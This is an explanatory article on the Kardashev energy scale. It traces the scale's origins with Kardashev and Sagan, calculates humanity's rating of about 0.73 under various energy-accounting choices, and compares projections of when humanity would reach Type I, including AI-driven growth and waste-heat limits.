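# Where humanity stands on the Kardashev scale of energy use

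## What does the Kardashev scale measure, and where does the figure 0.7 come from?

The Kardashev scale ranks civilizations by how much power they use, meaning energy per second, measured in watts. The Soviet radio astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed it in 1964 as an aid to the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI). Most writers now describe its three types as civilizations that command the energy of a planet (Type I), a star (Type II) or a galaxy (Type III). Humanity uses about 2 × 10^13 watts, or 20 terawatts (TW), counting all fuels and electricity. That comes to about 0.7 on the decimal version of the scale, which the American astronomer Carl Sagan suggested in 1973.

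Kardashev did not define Type I as the energy of a planet, and Sagan did not write down the formula that produces the 0.7, although their works are usually cited for the definition and the formula.

### Kardashev's problem

Kardashev wanted to know how much power a sender would need for ordinary radio telescopes to pick up its signal across interstellar distances. A transmitter that broadcasts in all directions spreads its power over an ever larger sphere, so the signal weakens with the square of the distance, and the receiver still has to pick it out of the background noise. Gurses (2026), in *A technological capability scale for civilizations from the Kardashev and Barrow scales*, describes how Kardashev turned power into a rate of information: he divided the power arriving at the antenna by a fixed amount of energy per bit, 100 times the thermal noise energy. For a transmitter of power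 P, an antenna of area A, a distance d and a noise temperature T, this gives

bits per second = (P × A / 4πd²) / (100 kT)

where k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts a temperature into an energy. Doubling the power doubles the rate, and doubling the distance cuts it to a quarter.

*Detectability of Extraterrestrial Technological Activities* (Lemarchand, 1993) gives transmission times for civilizations with different amounts of power. A civilization that put its star's whole output into a transmitter could send the contents of 100,000 average books across the galaxy, a distance of 100,000 light years, in 100 seconds of transmission. Sending the same books ten million light years would take a few weeks of transmission. A civilization with the output of a galaxy could send them ten billion light years in three seconds. The power humanity used in 1964 was about 10^14 times less than the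 star's output, so by the same proportion, sending the books across the galaxy with that power would take some 300 million years of transmission.

Kardashev's three types mark out these cases. Nielsen (2014), in *What Kardashev Really Said*, quotes the definitions, whose values in ergs per second convert to watts as follows:

- Type I has technology "close to the level presently attained on the earth" and uses about 4 × 10^12 watts.
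- Type II is capable of "harnessing the energy radiated by its own star", about 4 × 10^26 watts. Kardashev's example is a civilization that has built a Dyson sphere, a shell or swarm of structures around a star that captures its light.
- Type III possesses "energy on the scale of its own galaxy", about 4 × 10^37 watts, which is the output of 10^11 Suns.

Type I was therefore the Earth of Kardashev's own day. Time's *Space Mystery from Way Out*, a press report on his work, reports that he put the energy generated on Earth at about 4 billion kilowatts, the same 4 × 10^12 watts, and called the result a crude "Type One" civilization. Type I civilizations would also do the listening. Nielsen points out that Kardashev expected Types II and III to transmit, because only they would have enough energy to do so.

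Kardashev did not offer the scale as a theory of how civilizations must develop, and he called his estimates tentative. The astronomer Ćirković (2016) describes the scale as a rule of thumb for what a search might find, based on detectability, with steps that follow the way matter clumps into planets, stars and galaxies. The descriptions of the types do not always agree with their power figures. Most stars in the Milky Way are dimmer than the Sun, and a civilization that captured all the light of a dim red dwarf would meet the description of Type II but fall far short of 4 × 10^26 watts.

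### Sagan's decimals

Kardashev's types are also far apart and unevenly spaced. Type II uses 10^14 times the power of Type I, and Type III uses 10^11 times the power of Type II. In *The Cosmic Connection*, a popular book on the possibility of life elsewhere, Sagan (1973) spaced the types evenly, about a factor of ten billion apart, with Type II at 10^26 watts and Type III at 10^36. He also proposed finer divisions, in which a Type 1.0 civilization would use 10^16 watts for interstellar communication, Type 1.1 would use 10^17, Type 1.2 would use 10^18, and so on. He wrote that humanity would be "something like Type 0.7".

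Each tenth of a type is a factor of ten in power. Type 1.0 is 10^16 watts, so 0.9 is 10^15, 0.8 is 10^14 and 0.7 is 10^13, or 10 TW. That is a sensible round number for humanity's power use in the early 1970s, since Kardashev's figure for 1964 was 4 TW and today's is about 20 TW.

However, Sagan only implies the 10 TW figure. His only estimate of humanity's power use in that chapter is "something like" 10^15 or 10^16 watts, which would have put the Earth at 0.9 or 1.0 on his own scale. Humanity uses less than 10^15 watts even now. The exponent does not look like a misprint, because he also spells the numbers out in words and compares the total to a hundred trillion hundred-watt light bulbs, which also comes to 10^16 watts.

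The overestimate may explain why Sagan set Type 1.0 at 10^16 watts. He described a Type I civilization as one able to devote to communication the equivalent of the Earth's entire present power output. If he took that output to be 10^16 watts, the value for Type 1.0 follows from his definition. The online encyclopedia daviddarling.info also gives humanity's present power consumption as about 10^16 watts. Sagan does not show how he got 0.7. He may have had a better figure for total power in mind, or he may have been guessing at the part of the total that humanity could spare for signalling. Later writers have taken the number as a rating of total power.

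Sagan thought stored information might be a more significant measure than energy, and he proposed a second scale that rates it by letter. A stands for 10^6 bits, and each later letter stands for ten times as many as the one before. He rated humanity H on this scale and 0.7H on the two scales combined, although his estimate of 10^14 bits strictly corresponds to I.

### The formula

The decimal scale uses logarithms. The base-10 logarithm of a number, written log10, is the power to which one raises 10 to get that number. For example, log10 of 1,000 is 3 because 10^3 is 1,000, and log10 of 2,000, which lies between 10^3 and 10^4, is about 3.3. Multiplying a number by ten adds 1 to its logarithm.

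Under Sagan's rule, multiplying the power by ten adds 0.1 to the rating. The rating, K, must therefore be one tenth of the logarithm of the power P in watts, plus some constant c:

K = (log10 P) / 10 + c

Type 1.0 fixes the constant. At 10^16 watts the logarithm is 16, so 1 = 1.6 + c, and c is −0.6. Putting this back gives the usual form:

K = (log10 P − 6) / 10

The formula gives (26 − 6) / 10 = 2 at 10^26 watts and 3 at 10^36 watts, as it should. Sagan's rating implies 10 TW, or 10^13 watts, so log10 P is 13 and the formula gives (13 − 6) / 10 = 0.7.

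In *How Far Can Civilization Go?*, the SETI researcher Gray (2021) describes the same rule as taking the logarithm of the power in megawatts and dividing by ten. Zero on the scale is then one megawatt, roughly the muscle power of several thousand people or, in Gray's comparison, of a few active blue whales. Kardashev's original values are not whole numbers on this scale. Gurses calculates them as 0.66, 2.06 and 3.16, and gets 0.73 for humanity in 2025.

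Each tenth of a point on the scale represents a tenfold increase in power, so a civilization rated 0.7 uses a thousandth of the power of a Type I civilization, not seventy per cent of it. Doubling the power adds only 0.03 to the rating. By Gray's figures, humanity went from 0.58 in 1800 to 0.72 in 2015, which took roughly a twenty-five-fold increase in power. Sagan's figure of 0.7 has lasted so well because anything between about 3 and 32 TW rounds to it, and that range includes both Kardashev's estimate for 1964 and the power humanity uses today.

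Writers commonly credit the formula to Sagan, as Ćirković does. But the chapter of *The Cosmic Connection* that sets out the decimal scale contains no equation, only the three example values and the rating of 0.7. When Gray looked for the equation's origin in 2020, the earliest version he could find was in a Wikipedia article dated 27 November 2004, which cited Sagan's book, published more than thirty years earlier, as its source.

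The arithmetic is still faithful to Sagan, since his examples allow no other straight-line rule. But the formula omits his condition that the power be used for interstellar communication. If humanity put the output of one big power station, about 10^9 watts, into signals to other stars, it would rate 0.3 on a strict reading of Sagan's wording. Kardashev's definitions referred to total energy consumption. Modern ratings follow him in this but take their thresholds from Sagan.

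### Three meanings of Type I

Moving Type I from 4 × 10^12 to 10^16 watts raised the threshold 2,500-fold, and the new value has since become associated with Kardashev. *Toward Kardashev Type I* (2022), an article on the interstellar research site Centauri Dreams, says Kardashev himself chose 10^16 watts.

A third meaning equates Type I with all the sunlight that reaches the planet. The Earth intercepts about 1.7 × 10^17 watts of sunlight (its insolation). This is 17 times Sagan's threshold and rates 1.12 on the decimal scale. Gray's literature search traced this reading to a 1994 paper by Lemarchand, who had already presented it at a workshop in November 1992 and published it in an electronic journal in December 1993.

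Lemarchand combines all three meanings in one definition and attributes it to Kardashev. It describes Type I as a level near that of present-day civilization on Earth, with an energy capability equal to the sunlight reaching the planet, given as between 10^16 and 10^17 watts. No single civilization fits this description, because humanity in the early 1990s used less than a ten-thousandth of that sunlight, and the true amount of sunlight is above 10^17 watts.

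Popular accounts adopted the definition of Type I based on sunlight. Nielsen quotes the physicist Michio Kaku, who says a Type I civilization uses all the sunlight that strikes its planet and can perhaps also control earthquakes and build cities on the ocean. Nielsen also quotes the historian George Basalla, who attributed Sagan's 0.7 to humanity's inability to capture all the sunlight falling on the Earth. Sagan gave no such reason. He defined Type I by how much power a civilization could put into its signals, whatever the source of that power.

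Where humanity stands depends on which meaning applies:

| Meaning of Type I | Power (watts) | Rating on the decimal scale | Humanity's present 20 TW by comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Earth in 1964 (Kardashev) | 4 × 10^12 | 0.66 | 5 times the threshold |
| Sagan's Type 1.0 | 10^16 | 1.00 | 1/500 of the threshold |
| All sunlight reaching the Earth | 1.7 × 10^17 | 1.12 | about 1/8,500 of the threshold |

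One reader who commented on Nielsen's essay thought this was too pedantic. The reader argued that Kardashev used the types as illustrations, and that they are so many orders of magnitude apart that the shorthand of planet, star and galaxy does no harm. That seems right for SETI, since whether a telescope could detect a Type II civilization doesn't depend on whether Type I is off by a factor of 17.

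The choice of threshold matters when asking how far humanity is from Type I. The common remark that humanity has not yet reached Type I is true by Sagan's threshold and by the sunlight version, but false by Kardashev's own number, which humanity has met since he published the scale in 1964. Kardashev never specified how close to the Earth's level counted as "close", but as Nielsen argues, growth since 1964 has more than made up for any shortfall at the time.

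## What is humanity's rating today, and how much does it depend on how energy is counted?

Humanity's rating for 2025 is about 0.73. Two organisations publish world energy totals for that year, and their figures differ by 9%. The Energy Institute, a professional body, counts 600 exajoules (EJ; 1 EJ is 10^18 joules) in its *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026). The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental organisation, counts 655 EJ in its *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026). Both totals are for primary energy, which is energy as taken from nature, before losses in power stations and engines.

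### From exajoules to a rating

The Energy Institute's exact total is 600.31 EJ. It takes four steps to turn this into a rating:

1. Write the total in joules: 600.31 EJ is 6.0031 × 10^20 joules.
2. Divide by the number of seconds in a year, which is 365 × 24 × 60 × 60 = 31,536,000. The result is 1.904 × 10^13 watts, or 19.0 TW.
3. Take the base-10 logarithm, which is 13.280.
4. Subtract 6 and divide by 10, which gives 0.728.

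The same calculation converts the IEA's 655 EJ to 20.8 TW, a rating of 0.732. The round figure of 20 TW corresponds to about 630 EJ a year and a rating of 0.73.

Several researchers have made the same calculation for other years. Gray's series begins in 1800. In a 2022 projection of humanity's progress on the scale, Jiang and co-authors used 0.728 for 2018. *Forecasting the progression of human civilization on the Kardashev Scale through 2060* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) gives a present rating of 0.7276, and the growth it reports since 2020 implies that this rating is for 2020. The table's power figures for 2018 and 2020 are calculated from the published ratings.

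| Year | Power (TW) | Rating | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800 | 0.64 | 0.58 | Gray |
| 1900 | 1.4 | 0.61 | Gray |
| 1965 | 4.9 | 0.67 | Gray |
| 2000 | 13 | 0.71 | Gray |
| 2015 | 17 | 0.72 | Gray |
| 2018 | 19 | 0.728 | Jiang and co-authors |
| 2020 | 18.9 | 0.7276 | Zhang and colleagues |
| 2025 | 19.0 | 0.728 | calculated from the Energy Institute total |
| 2025 | 20.8 | 0.732 | calculated from the IEA total |

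### Why the rating hardly moves

Humanity's power use has grown about thirtyfold since 1800, but its rating has risen by only 0.15 because the scale is logarithmic. A 1% increase in power adds 0.0004 to the rating, a 10% increase adds 0.004, and a doubling adds 0.03.

As a result, the rating has barely changed in recent years. By the Energy Institute's count, the world used 15% more energy in 2025 than in 2015, which raised the rating from 0.722 to 0.728. In 2020, the first year of the Covid-19 pandemic, energy use fell by more than 4% and the rating fell by 0.002.

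Errors shrink in the same way, so the first two decimal places are quite reliable, but the later ones carry little information. A difference of 0.0001 in the rating corresponds to 0.23% of world energy use, or about 1.4 EJ, which is slightly less than Chile uses in a year. The two totals for 2025 differ by much more, 55 EJ.

Zhang and colleagues give their projected ratings to five decimal places, including 0.72999 for 2025. At that precision, the assumed length of the year changes the rating. Their projected 629.07 EJ gives 0.72996 if the year is counted as 365.25 days instead of 365.

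The last rows of the table show how a difference in counting can hide real growth. The ratings for 2018 and 2025 are both 0.728, but the Energy Institute's figures are 553 EJ for 2018, which gives 0.724, and 533 EJ for 2020, which gives 0.723. Zhang and colleagues' rating of 0.7276 for 2018 corresponds to about 595 EJ a year, a level that the Energy Institute's current series does not reach until 2025. Part of the gap between the two 2018 figures probably comes from a change in how the Energy Institute treats renewable electricity.

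### What counts as energy use

Humanity's rating is lower if only useful energy is counted, rather than all primary energy. Ember, an energy think tank, says in its foreword to the Energy Institute review that two-thirds of the world's energy supply is wasted as heat. The remaining third is 200 EJ a year, or 6.3 TW, which lowers the rating to 0.680. Carbon Brief's *Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source of new energy in 2025* applies the two-thirds loss only to fossil fuels, which make up 86% of the supply. That leaves about 255 EJ a year and a rating of 0.691.

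Energy delivered to users is less than primary energy but more than useful energy. It excludes the heat lost at power stations but includes the energy in petrol that car engines later waste. A rating based on delivered energy must therefore fall between about 0.68 and 0.73.

Primary energy is the better measure for SETI, because nearly all the energy a civilization uses ends up as heat, whether or not it does useful work first, and a distant astronomer would be looking for all of that heat. It is an odder measure of technological progress, because using energy more efficiently can lower a civilization's rating. Ember notes that an electric vehicle needs less than a third of the energy of one with a combustion engine. If humanity replaced all its fossil fuels with electricity from wind and sunlight, and did the same work without the waste, its rating would fall from 0.728 to about 0.69.

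**Wind, solar, hydro and nuclear electricity.** The primary input to a coal-fired power station is the energy in the coal. A wind turbine burns no fuel, so statisticians have to choose what to count. Until 2025 the Energy Institute used a fossil-fuel equivalent method, which counted wind power as the fuel a conventional station would have needed to generate the same electricity. It now counts only the electricity generated by wind, hydropower and solar panels, because the old method included conversion losses that never took place.

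The old method would add an estimated 53 EJ to the 2025 world total and raise the rating from 0.728 to 0.732, about as much as the rating gains in five or six years at recent growth rates. It counts the fuel that conventional power stations would have burned to generate the same electricity. Solar panels generated nearly 2,700 terawatt-hours (TWh), according to the IEA, and the Energy Institute's shares of world electricity imply about 2,600 TWh from wind. Together these come to 19 EJ, and hydropower adds 16 EJ. If conventional stations turn 40% of their fuel into electricity, they would need 88 EJ of fuel to generate those 35 EJ, which is 53 EJ more than the electricity itself.

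The Energy Institute treats nuclear power differently because a reactor produces heat before electricity. It counts the heat, assuming that a third of it becomes electricity. Nuclear power therefore contributes 31 EJ to the 2025 total and hydropower only 16 EJ, although hydropower generated over 50% more electricity. Counting nuclear power by its electrical output would remove 21 EJ and lower the rating to 0.726.

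One could also count the sunlight that falls on solar panels. If the panels convert a fifth of it, this adds 39 EJ, or 0.003 on the scale. This would be more consistent when comparing humanity's energy use with all the sunlight reaching the Earth.

The Energy Institute counts only commercially traded fuels and modern renewables, so it leaves out the wood that households gather for cooking. The IEA counts 101 EJ of renewables, while the Energy Institute's review counts 52 EJ of hydropower and other renewables. Most of the difference must be firewood and other plant matter that people burn directly for heat. Adding the 49 EJ difference to the Energy Institute's total raises humanity's rating to 0.731.

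This accounts for most of the gap between the two world totals, but their fossil fuel figures also differ. The IEA counts 13 EJ more coal than the Energy Institute and 7 EJ less oil.

Neither total includes food. A person at rest uses about 100 watts, so 8.2 billion people need at least 0.8 TW, which would add 0.002 to the rating. Farms also grow animal feed, straw and other plant matter that people don't eat. If all of this together held ten times the energy of the food, counting it would bring the rating to 0.744.

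The table applies each choice separately to the Energy Institute's total for 2025.

| What is counted | Power (TW) | Rating | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy Institute total | 19.0 | 0.728 | – |
| Useful energy only, at one-third of the total | 6.3 | 0.680 | −0.048 |
| Nuclear power by its electrical output | 18.4 | 0.726 | −0.002 |
| Wind, solar and hydropower as equivalent fuel | 20.7 | 0.732 | +0.004 |
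| Firewood and other biomass included | 20.6 | 0.731 | +0.003 |
| Food included | 19.9 | 0.730 | +0.002 |
| All crops and fodder included, at ten times the food | 27.3 | 0.744 | +0.016 |

Together, all the upward adjustments for fuel, biomass and crops raise the total to about 30 TW and the rating to 0.748. Ratings for 2025 therefore range from 0.68 to just under 0.75, depending on how energy is counted. That is a nearly fivefold difference in power, but every rating in the range rounds to Sagan's 0.7.

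These choices matter more for past ratings. Gray's figure for 1800 is equivalent to about 20 EJ a year, and most of that must have been firewood and other traditional fuels, because coal mining was still small and there was almost no oil or gas industry. Even if coal had supplied a twentieth of the total, counting only coal would lower the rating for 1800 from 0.58 to 0.45. A series that counts firewood in 1800 but only commercial fuels today will understate how much energy use has grown.

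### The threshold makes a bigger difference

Humanity's rating depends far more on how much power counts as Type I than on any of these accounting choices. If 1.0 stood for all the sunlight reaching the Earth instead of 10^16 watts, and each tenth of a point still meant a factor of ten in power, the rating for 2025 would drop from 0.73 to 0.60, close to Gray's rating for 1900 on the usual scale. If 1.0 stood for Kardashev's own figure of 4 × 10^12 watts, the 2025 rating would rise to 1.07.

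Humanity uses 1/525 of Sagan's 10^16 watts by the Energy Institute's total and 1/481 by the IEA's. Measured against the sunlight threshold instead, the share falls to about 1/8,500. A stated fraction of Type I therefore means little unless the threshold is named, but the source of the energy data hardly matters.

### Measures other than power

Gray also rated humanity by the information it stores, its population and the mass of everything it has built. His composite rating for 2015 is 0.72 for power, 1.50 for information, 0.99 for population and 0.75 for constructions. The information rating uses the power formula with bits in place of watts, so 10^21 bits rates 1.5. The construction rating uses mass in tonnes instead, which Gray puts at 3 × 10^13. The population rating is a tenth of the logarithm of the number of people, without the subtraction used in the other formulas.

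These levels depend on the units and on where each scale starts, so they don't show that humanity is twice as advanced in information as in power. The same constructions would rate 1.05 if they were measured in kilograms instead of tonnes. A population of 7.4 billion would rate 0.39 if the population formula subtracted 6, as the others do.

The information rating is also much less certain than the power rating. Gray took an estimate of 10^18 bits for 1998 and assumed that the total grew by 50% a year, which gives a rating of 1.5 for 2015. With growth of 1% a year, the rating would be 1.2. The two growth rates give bit counts that differ by a factor of nearly a thousand, whereas the different ways of counting energy give totals that differ by a factor of five at most.

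Changes over time are more informative. On Gray's formula, the rating for stored information rose from 0.8 in 1973, based on Sagan's estimate of 10^14 bits, to at least 1.2 by 2015. The amount of stored information grew more than ten-thousandfold while power use roughly doubled. Some of the increase comes from counting more kinds of information, since Sagan relied largely on the holdings of big libraries and later estimates include film, sound recordings and computers. Even so, the spread of computers and digital storage was one of the largest technological changes of those decades, yet the power rating rose by only about 0.03.

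## When would humanity reach Type I?

Published dates for Type I range from the early 2100s to the year 6498, and the best-known is 2371. Type I here means Sagan's 10^16 watts, about 500 times the 20 TW that humanity uses now. The dates differ mainly because they are based on different growth rates for energy use, and small differences compound over centuries.

### Where 2371 comes from

The date comes from *Avoiding the Great Filter* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2022), which appeared in the journal *Galaxies*. The calculation treats each group of energy sources separately:

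1. Fossil fuels keep growing at their average rate since 1971 until 2030, then fall to 1% of their 2030 level by 2050. The decline starts at 2% a year and steepens to 39%. Jiang and colleagues chose this path to match the IEA's call for net zero emissions by 2050.
2. Renewables grow by 2.17% a year, their average from 1971 to 2018.
3. Nuclear power grows by 2.47% a year, which is the IEA's most favourable scenario. The average since 1971 was 7.53%, but from 1998 to 2017 it was only 0.55%.
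4. Renewables and nuclear power continue at these rates until the total reaches 10^16 watts.

The paper does not set out the arithmetic beyond 2050, so the table is a rough reconstruction. It starts from about 2.6 TW of renewables and 0.94 TW of nuclear power in 2018, and the ratio between them agrees with the paper's equations.

| Year | Fossil fuels (TW) | Renewables (TW) | Nuclear (TW) | Total (TW) |
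|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 15.5 | 2.6 | 0.94 | 19.0 |
| 2050 | 0.2 | 5.2 | 2.1 | 7.4 |
| 2371 | negligible | 5,080 | 5,170 | 10,250 |

The reconstructed total passes 10,000 TW, or 10^16 watts, in 2370, a year before the published date.

The total for 2050 is well under half of today's and would lower humanity's rating to 0.69. In this model, fossil fuels disappear much faster than other sources grow. Some fall in total energy use is plausible, since most of the energy in fossil fuels is lost as heat, but Jiang and colleagues do not give that as a reason. If low-carbon sources replaced the lost fuel and kept the total at 20 TW in 2050, the same growth rates would lead to Type I about 45 years earlier.

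After 2050, energy use in the model simply grows exponentially, at a little over 2% a year for three centuries. Lowering the growth rates of both nuclear power and renewables by half a percentage point delays Type I to about 2465. Slow nuclear growth alone would cause a shorter delay. If nuclear power grew at 0.55% a year, it would contribute almost nothing, but renewables alone would reach 10^16 watts in about 2402.

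The years since 2018 do not clearly favour a faster or slower path. At the assumed rates, renewables would have supplied 95 EJ in 2025, but the IEA counts 101 EJ. Nuclear power would have supplied 35 EJ that year, but the Energy Institute counts 31 EJ.

Jiang and colleagues describe their date as "possibly biased towards the earlier end of the rational range". They consider 2.47% growth in nuclear power a major challenge, and their model depends on favourable politics and finance far into the future.

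### A forecast of millennia

A 2023 study by Zhang and colleagues reached a much less hopeful conclusion. It gives no year for reaching Type I, so the 2371 date does not come from it, although Antong Zhang worked on both papers.

That study used a random forest, a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees, which sort cases by their characteristics. The researchers trained it on data from 66 countries, including economic output, population, temperature, rainfall and human demand on land and other biological resources. They then fed it projections of these variables for 40 major countries. A second method, which extends a series from its past values, estimated those countries' share of world energy use. Together, the two methods project world energy use of 887 EJ in 2060, a Kardashev rating of 0.7449.

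The model almost perfectly matched historical data that the researchers had held back from training. That is a much easier test than forecasting forty years ahead, because the held-back data came from the same period as the training data. Methods based on decision trees are also poor at following a trend beyond the range of their training data. This may explain why the forecast rises so unevenly, by 68 EJ between 2025 and 2030 but only 6 EJ between 2050 and 2055.

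Zhang and colleagues conclude that reaching Type I may take millennia if energy strategies and technologies stay on their present course. They also tried a scenario in which nuclear fusion arrives around 2060 and speeds up growth as much as the Second Industrial Revolution did. Fusion raised humanity's rating for 2100 only from 0.7534 to 0.7719.

The paper that gives the 2371 estimate criticises a 2021 projection by Namboodiripad and Nimal for assuming that the rating rises in a straight line over time. Because the rating is logarithmic, a straight-line rise means constant percentage growth in power. The criticism therefore applies equally to the 2371 estimate.

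However, their own forecast has energy use rising by 258 EJ between 2025 and 2060, which is equivalent to either 1% a year or 7.4 EJ a year, and it does not show which pattern will continue afterward. Humanity would reach Type I in about 2660 if energy use kept growing by 1% a year, but would need more than 42,000 years if it grew by 7.4 EJ a year. The estimate of "millennia" therefore depends on assuming growth close to a fixed amount each year.

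### The other dates

Namboodiripad and Nimal estimated that humanity would reach Type I in 2347. Jiang and colleagues called this estimate overly simplified and somewhat optimistic, but their more detailed model gave a date only 24 years later.

Kaku wrote in *The Physics of Interstellar Travel* (2008) that humanity might reach Type I in 100 to 200 years if energy use grew by about 3% a year. That is too soon for Sagan's threshold, which required energy use to grow about 600-fold from its 2008 level. At 3% a year, it would grow 19-fold in one century and 370-fold in two.

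*Energy, Incessant Obsolescence, and the First Interstellar Missions* (Millis, 2011) projects that humanity will reach Type I in 2390 if energy use keeps growing at 1.89% a year, its average from 1980 to 2007. The paper's early and late dates, 2209 and 6498, come from adding and subtracting one standard deviation of the yearly growth rates. This range is too wide because years of fast and slow growth partly cancel out over a long period. Growth in a single year often differs from the average by 1.7 percentage points, but if the years were independent, the uncertainty in the 27-year average would be only about 0.3 points, and the range would shrink to roughly 2330 to 2470. Millis also set Type I at 2.1 × 10^16 watts, which he meant to be all the sunlight reaching the Earth but is only about an eighth of it. With Sagan's threshold, the middle date becomes 2351.

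A more recent preprint, *From Earthbound to Stars* (Jiang and Das, 2025), gives 2271 as the date for reaching a threshold of 2.03 × 10^17 watts. This date is not reliable, because the paper gives 2636 for the much lower threshold of 10^16 watts at the same nuclear growth rate, so humanity would pass the higher threshold 365 years before the lower one. The paper's formula for renewable energy, which grows by 4% a year, gives roughly 2255 for 10^16 watts and 2330 for the higher threshold.

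| Estimate | Growth a year | Threshold (watts) | Date of Type I |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaku | about 3% | not stated | about 2108–2208 |
| Millis, early | 3.62% | 2.1 × 10^16 | 2209 |
| Jiang and Das | 4% renewables, 1.57% nuclear | 2.03 × 10^17 | 2271 |
| Namboodiripad and Nimal | about 1.9%, implied by the date | 10^16 | 2347 |
| Jiang and colleagues | 2.17% renewables, 2.47% nuclear | 10^16 | 2371 |
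| Millis, middle | 1.89% | 2.1 × 10^16 | 2390 |
| Gray | 1% | 10^16 | 2654 |
| Millis, late | 0.16% | 2.1 × 10^16 | 6498 |
| Zhang and colleagues | slowing in percentage terms | 10^16 | "millennia" |

Most of these dates follow from one short formula. If energy use grows by a fraction r each year, the time it takes to grow 500-fold is

years = log10(500) / log10(1 + r)

The 500-fold increase in energy use needed to reach Type I would take 625 years at 1% annual growth, 314 years at 2% and 210 years at 3%. The threshold matters less than the growth rate. Raising it 17-fold, to all the sunlight reaching the Earth, adds about 140 years at 2% growth. If energy use instead rises by a fixed 7.4 EJ a year, the 500-fold increase takes about 42,500 years.

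### Has growth been exponential?

Gurovich (2026), in *Kardashev's Conundrum*, tested constant percentage growth against world energy figures for 1965 to 2024. The test rejects only the 1% annual growth that Kardashev assumed, which was too low, although the paper's subtitle describes the result as a falsification of exponential energy growth. Starting from Kardashev's 4 TW in 1964, growth of 1% a year would have reached 7.3 TW by 2024, while the actual figure was 20.2 TW.

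Gurovich then estimated the growth rate from the data and got 2.01% a year, with a margin of error of only a few hundredths of a percentage point. Gurovich accepts that this margin is too narrow, because energy use in one year is closely related to energy use the year before. A straight line that rises by 0.244 TW a year fits the data with no statistically significant difference in quality.

Extended into the future, the exponential curve reaches Type I in about 2333, while the straight line takes about 41,000 years. Sixty years of data are too few to choose between them. Energy use has grown by about 1.4% a year over the past decade, which is closer to the straight line's current rate of about 1.2% than to the exponential's 2%. But that decade includes the pandemic, and even 1.4% growth, if it lasted, would bring humanity to Type I in about 450 years.

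Gurovich also argues against lasting exponential growth because resources are finite and waste heat would make an Earth-like planet uninhabitable. This is a stronger argument than Gurovich's objection that energy use fell in 2009 and 2020, whereas an exponential with a positive growth rate never falls. Those two declines are a weak argument against using an average growth rate, and a rising straight line never falls either.

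### Could AI make growth much faster?

All these projections take their growth rates from an economy in which people do most of the work. Reaching Type I requires a 500-fold increase in energy use, or about nine doublings. At 2% annual growth, each doubling takes 35 years. If AI and robots could double the size of industry every year, and energy use kept pace, humanity would reach Type I nine years after that growth began.

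In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025), researchers at the organisation Forethought, describe three stages by which this might happen. They call the paper a rough research note. In the first stage, AI directs human workers. In the second, robot factories build more robots without human labour, and in the third, nanotechnology takes over production. They estimate that physical output would rise tenfold in the first stage, with a factor of two from more productive workers, three from better-run organisations and two from more people in manual work. A tenfold rise in energy use at this stage, before robots replace human workers, would add 0.1 to humanity's rating.

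Growth could continue beyond that because robots can make more robots. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) used data on US industry to estimate that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. The method uses input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others, to calculate how quickly an economy could reproduce its machines and buildings if labour were free. Binder discusses it in the Forethought podcast *How fast is post AGI growth*. In another Forethought podcast, *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss the case for doubling times as short as a week.

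Growth could be slower for several reasons. Building robots takes longer than copying software, and Forethought's newsletter version of *The Industrial Explosion* suggests that robot technology takes one to four years to double in efficiency, while AI algorithms take a year or less. Raw materials could run short, and governments could restrict growth. Binder replies that scarce materials are not an absolute limit, that yearly doubling is possible even under heavy regulation, and that competition would make it difficult for any country to limit its own growth.

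These replies make a short period of very fast growth plausible, but they give weaker support for nine doublings. Input-output tables describe an economy of roughly today's size, with today's mines and building sites, so they do not show whether an economy hundreds of times larger could grow as fast. The estimate also depends on full automation, since any task that still needed people would slow down the rest. And energy use might grow more slowly than output, as it has in recent decades. If it doubled only every two years, nine doublings would take 18 years, and humanity would still reach Type I long before 2371.

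### The heat limit

Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. This heat now adds about 0.04 watts per square metre, averaged over the Earth's surface, compared with 2.7 from the greenhouse gases humans have added. If people used energy at a rate of 10^16 watts, the heat would add about 20.

Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, give a simple equation for the warming. A planet's temperature settles where the heat it radiates matches the heat it receives, and the radiated heat rises with the fourth power of the temperature. If Q is the added heat per square metre, S is the strength of the sunlight (1,360 watts per square metre), A is the fraction the planet reflects (0.3) and T is its original temperature, the warming ΔT is given by

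ΔT / T = (1 + 4Q / ((1 − A) × S))^(1/4) − 1

For Q = 19.6, the exact value at 10^16 watts, the term added to 1 is 0.082. The fourth root of 1.082 is about 1.02, so the temperature rises by about 2%. The Earth's average temperature is 288 kelvin (15 °C), so the warming is about 5.8 °C. The equation leaves out feedbacks such as extra water vapour in the air. In a test against climate simulations of industrial regions, it gave 0.36 °C where the simulations gave 0.44 to 0.54 °C, so the true warming is probably higher.

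Balbi and Lingam cite research suggesting that rapid warming of about 6 °C could cause biodiversity to collapse worldwide, and that 12 °C could make large parts of the Earth uninhabitable for humans and most other mammals. By their equation, 12 °C corresponds to about 2.2 × 10^16 watts. Humanity would reach that level of energy use 40 years after Type I at 2% annual growth, or just over a year after Type I if energy use doubled every year.

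These figures assume that the energy adds to the sunlight the Earth already absorbs, as energy from nuclear power and fossil fuels does. In the reconstruction of the 2371 estimate, nuclear power alone would warm the Earth by about 3 °C.

Solar power on the ground would cause less warming, because most of the sunlight would have become heat anyway. Solar panels add heat only if they reflect less light back into space than the surface they cover. Balbi and Lingam calculate that perfectly black panels would add at most 0.3 watts of heat for each watt of sunlight captured. At 10^16 watts, this would warm the planet by about 1.8 °C instead of 5.8 °C.

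But this assumes that the panels turn all the sunlight into useful energy. Panels that convert a fifth of it would have to capture five times as much, and if they were perfectly black, the added heat could reach 1.5 watts for each watt of electricity. That is about half the heat from nuclear power, which releases about 3 watts per watt of electricity because reactors convert only a third of their heat. Panels over dark ocean would add much less heat than panels over bright ground, because they would hardly change how much light the Earth reflects. At Millis's average of 164 watts of sunlight per square metre, panels that are 20% efficient would have to cover about 60% of the Earth's surface, or twice its land area, to generate 10^16 watts.

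Collecting sunlight in space avoids the shortage of room on Earth. But if satellites beamed the energy down, all of it would be extra heat, because that sunlight would otherwise have missed the Earth. Only energy used away from the planet avoids the heat limit. Factories and computers in orbit could take humanity past 10^16 watts without warming the Earth, as long as they sent their waste heat into space.

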